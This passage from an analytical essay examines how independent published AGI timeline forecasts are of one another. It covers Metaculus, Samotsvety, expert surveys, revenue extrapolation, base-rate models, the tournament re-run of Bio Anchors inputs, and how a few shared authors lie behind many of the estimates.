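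Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, change faster. Its median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 in October 2022, so about 31 years of that 37-year fall came before ChatGPT appeared, while most of the change in the survey forecasts came afterwards. The difference in timing suggests that the two groups weren't simply copying each other, but it doesn't show whether Metaculus users were responding to new AI systems, to Bio Anchors or to both. The site's criteria are also easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which should make its date earlier.

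An update from Samotsvety, a team chosen for its record in forecasting contests, is direct evidence that the team's judgment drew on explicit models. The update moved the team's dates earlier, and Epoch AI, which had already published its review, revised the review's numbers. Epoch AI attributes much of the change to the team giving less weight to base-rate models and more to models of how the technology works. Among judgment-based forecasts, Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight, Cotra 17% and Karnofsky 12%. At least 69% of the combined judgment therefore came from people who had used explicit models, so its median of 2045 is not an independent check on those models.

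The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs a panel of AI experts, reports much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but a difference of 16 years or more from the recent models is hard to explain by wording alone.

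This could be a sign that the models share an error. But the experts, though independent, may be wrong themselves. The institute has also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### Revenue and base rates

Extrapolating revenue doesn't rely on estimates of FLOP, brains or time horizons. In December 2025 the AI Futures team used Epoch AI's data to put revenue at the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in about six years.

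The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the threshold. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring it forward by only 1.6 years, but growth of 3-fold a year puts it in autumn 2033 and 2-fold puts it in spring 2038. The team points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. This sector has not levelled off so far. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

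An error in METR's task lengths or in the training requirement would not affect this calculation, which makes it a useful check. But revenue and compute depend on each other. Companies buy chips because they expect revenue from customers, who pay for the better models those chips have produced. If the boom ended, the revenue and compute trends would fail together. Investment is an even weaker check because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the firms that make the largest investments are often the ones that make the boldest predictions.

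Base-rate models share the fewest inputs with the other models. One, which Epoch AI describes as semi-informative priors, is based on the run of failed trials so far and gives transformative AI an 11% chance by 2050. Another counts how many times the world economy has doubled between past changes in the mode of production, and gives 8%. Neither supports a date around 2030, but they can't refute one, because they leave out almost everything researchers have learned about how AI improves.

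Including the base-rate models greatly changes the consensus, though. When Epoch AI averaged Bio Anchors with the other explicit models, the median moved from 2052 to 2089, even though Bio Anchors had half the weight. It is reasonable to set the base-rate models aside as uninformative, but doing so also removes the main source of disagreement.

### The tournament forecasters' inputs

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* is a rare test of a model with other people's inputs. It replaced Cotra's figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with the tournament forecasters' predictions and kept her training requirement. This moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090.

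Spending growth mattered most. Cotra's forecast implies that spending doubles about every two and a half years, a thousandfold increase over 25 years. Even under the forecasters' most aggressive figures, spending doubles only every six years or more, an increase of about 18-fold. The comparison of algorithmic progress was looser, because the tournament's questions were about image classifiers up to 2030 and the study had to extrapolate the answers to 2100.

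Someone who had worked with the tournament's organisers then weighed the two sets of arguments and chose these values: $650 million for the most expensive run of 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and a compute requirement that halves every 1.3 to 2.3 years. With these values, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, close to the 47% that Epoch AI reports for the original.

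Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the study, objected that it left out the input that mattered most to him. He said that changing only Cotra's training requirement, to one he found reasonable, gives a median of around 2030.

Bio Anchors can produce 2030, 2050 or 2090, depending on who chooses its inputs. This is good evidence that the model's structure doesn't force its users to agree, and that their agreement has come more from sharing its numbers. When the tournament asked the superforecasters directly about AGI, their probabilities implied a median between 2050 and 2100, which is consistent with their inputs.

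The study also shows why independence shouldn't be valued for its own sake. The forecasters' numbers were more independent of Cotra's than almost any others in the field, but their spending forecasts were much worse than hers. Even their highest figure for the most expensive training run of 2025 was several times too low. They made their predictions in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released but after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

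### The same people in several places

Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy, so the brain estimate, the training requirement and the first detailed takeoff model came from one foundation. Davidson, one of the leading compute-based forecasters, also wrote the best-known alternative to compute-based forecasting, the semi-informative priors model, which Epoch AI's staff rated highest among the base-rate approaches.

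Epoch AI helped program the Takeoff Speeds model, and its own model, *GATE*, borrows heavily from earlier work by the people who built it. The *GATE* team included Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had written the studies of research returns and of the physical limits of chips, Ho and Besiroglu had worked on the language-model estimate, and Barnett and Besiroglu had created the Direct Approach. Much of the support that appears to come from several publications therefore comes from the same few people.

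The AI Futures team has links to the others too. Scott Alexander co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and later wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Reviewers also overlap. Crox thanked Davidson for extensive discussion of the re-run of Davidson's model and thanked Ben Cottier, whose cost estimates Epoch AI uses, for feedback. Sarma and colleagues thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo. In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI thanked Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of one of the surveys it weighed.

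None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a result. In a field this small, the people best able to check a model have usually built one. They also disagree strongly with each other. Kokotajlo's preferred training requirement was more than five orders of magnitude below Cotra's combined median, and his team has since stopped basing the requirement on the brain.

Reviewers may overlook assumptions they share with the modeller. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody outside the small group of modellers has systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasts, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. They recommend funding institutions with no stake in the forecasts to do this work. It would be more useful than another opinion from inside the field.

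### The case for reusing numbers

Modellers often have good reason to borrow a published estimate. It may be the best one, and sharing a good measurement does little harm. Epoch AI has spent years collecting records of training runs, and a forecaster who ignored them to stay independent would probably do worse, as the tournament forecasters did on spending. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most reliable signals available.

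Reuse also makes models easier to compare. Davidson could compare his dates with those of Bio Anchors at the same requirement, so the six-year difference at 1e36 FLOP had to come from other parts of the models. If he had also invented a new requirement, nobody could have separated its effect from the effect of his changes to the model.

Perhaps the strongest argument for sharing inputs is that people can correct an error everywhere at once, which they couldn't do if everyone made private estimates. When METR fixed its fitting procedure in March 2026, everyone who used its time-horizon estimates could update from the same table. Crox could put new growth rates into Davidson's model because the model was public and its inputs were clearly labeled.

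This only works if modellers also update the estimates they borrow. Epoch AI used Cotra's requirement for 2020 algorithms in *GATE* without updating it.
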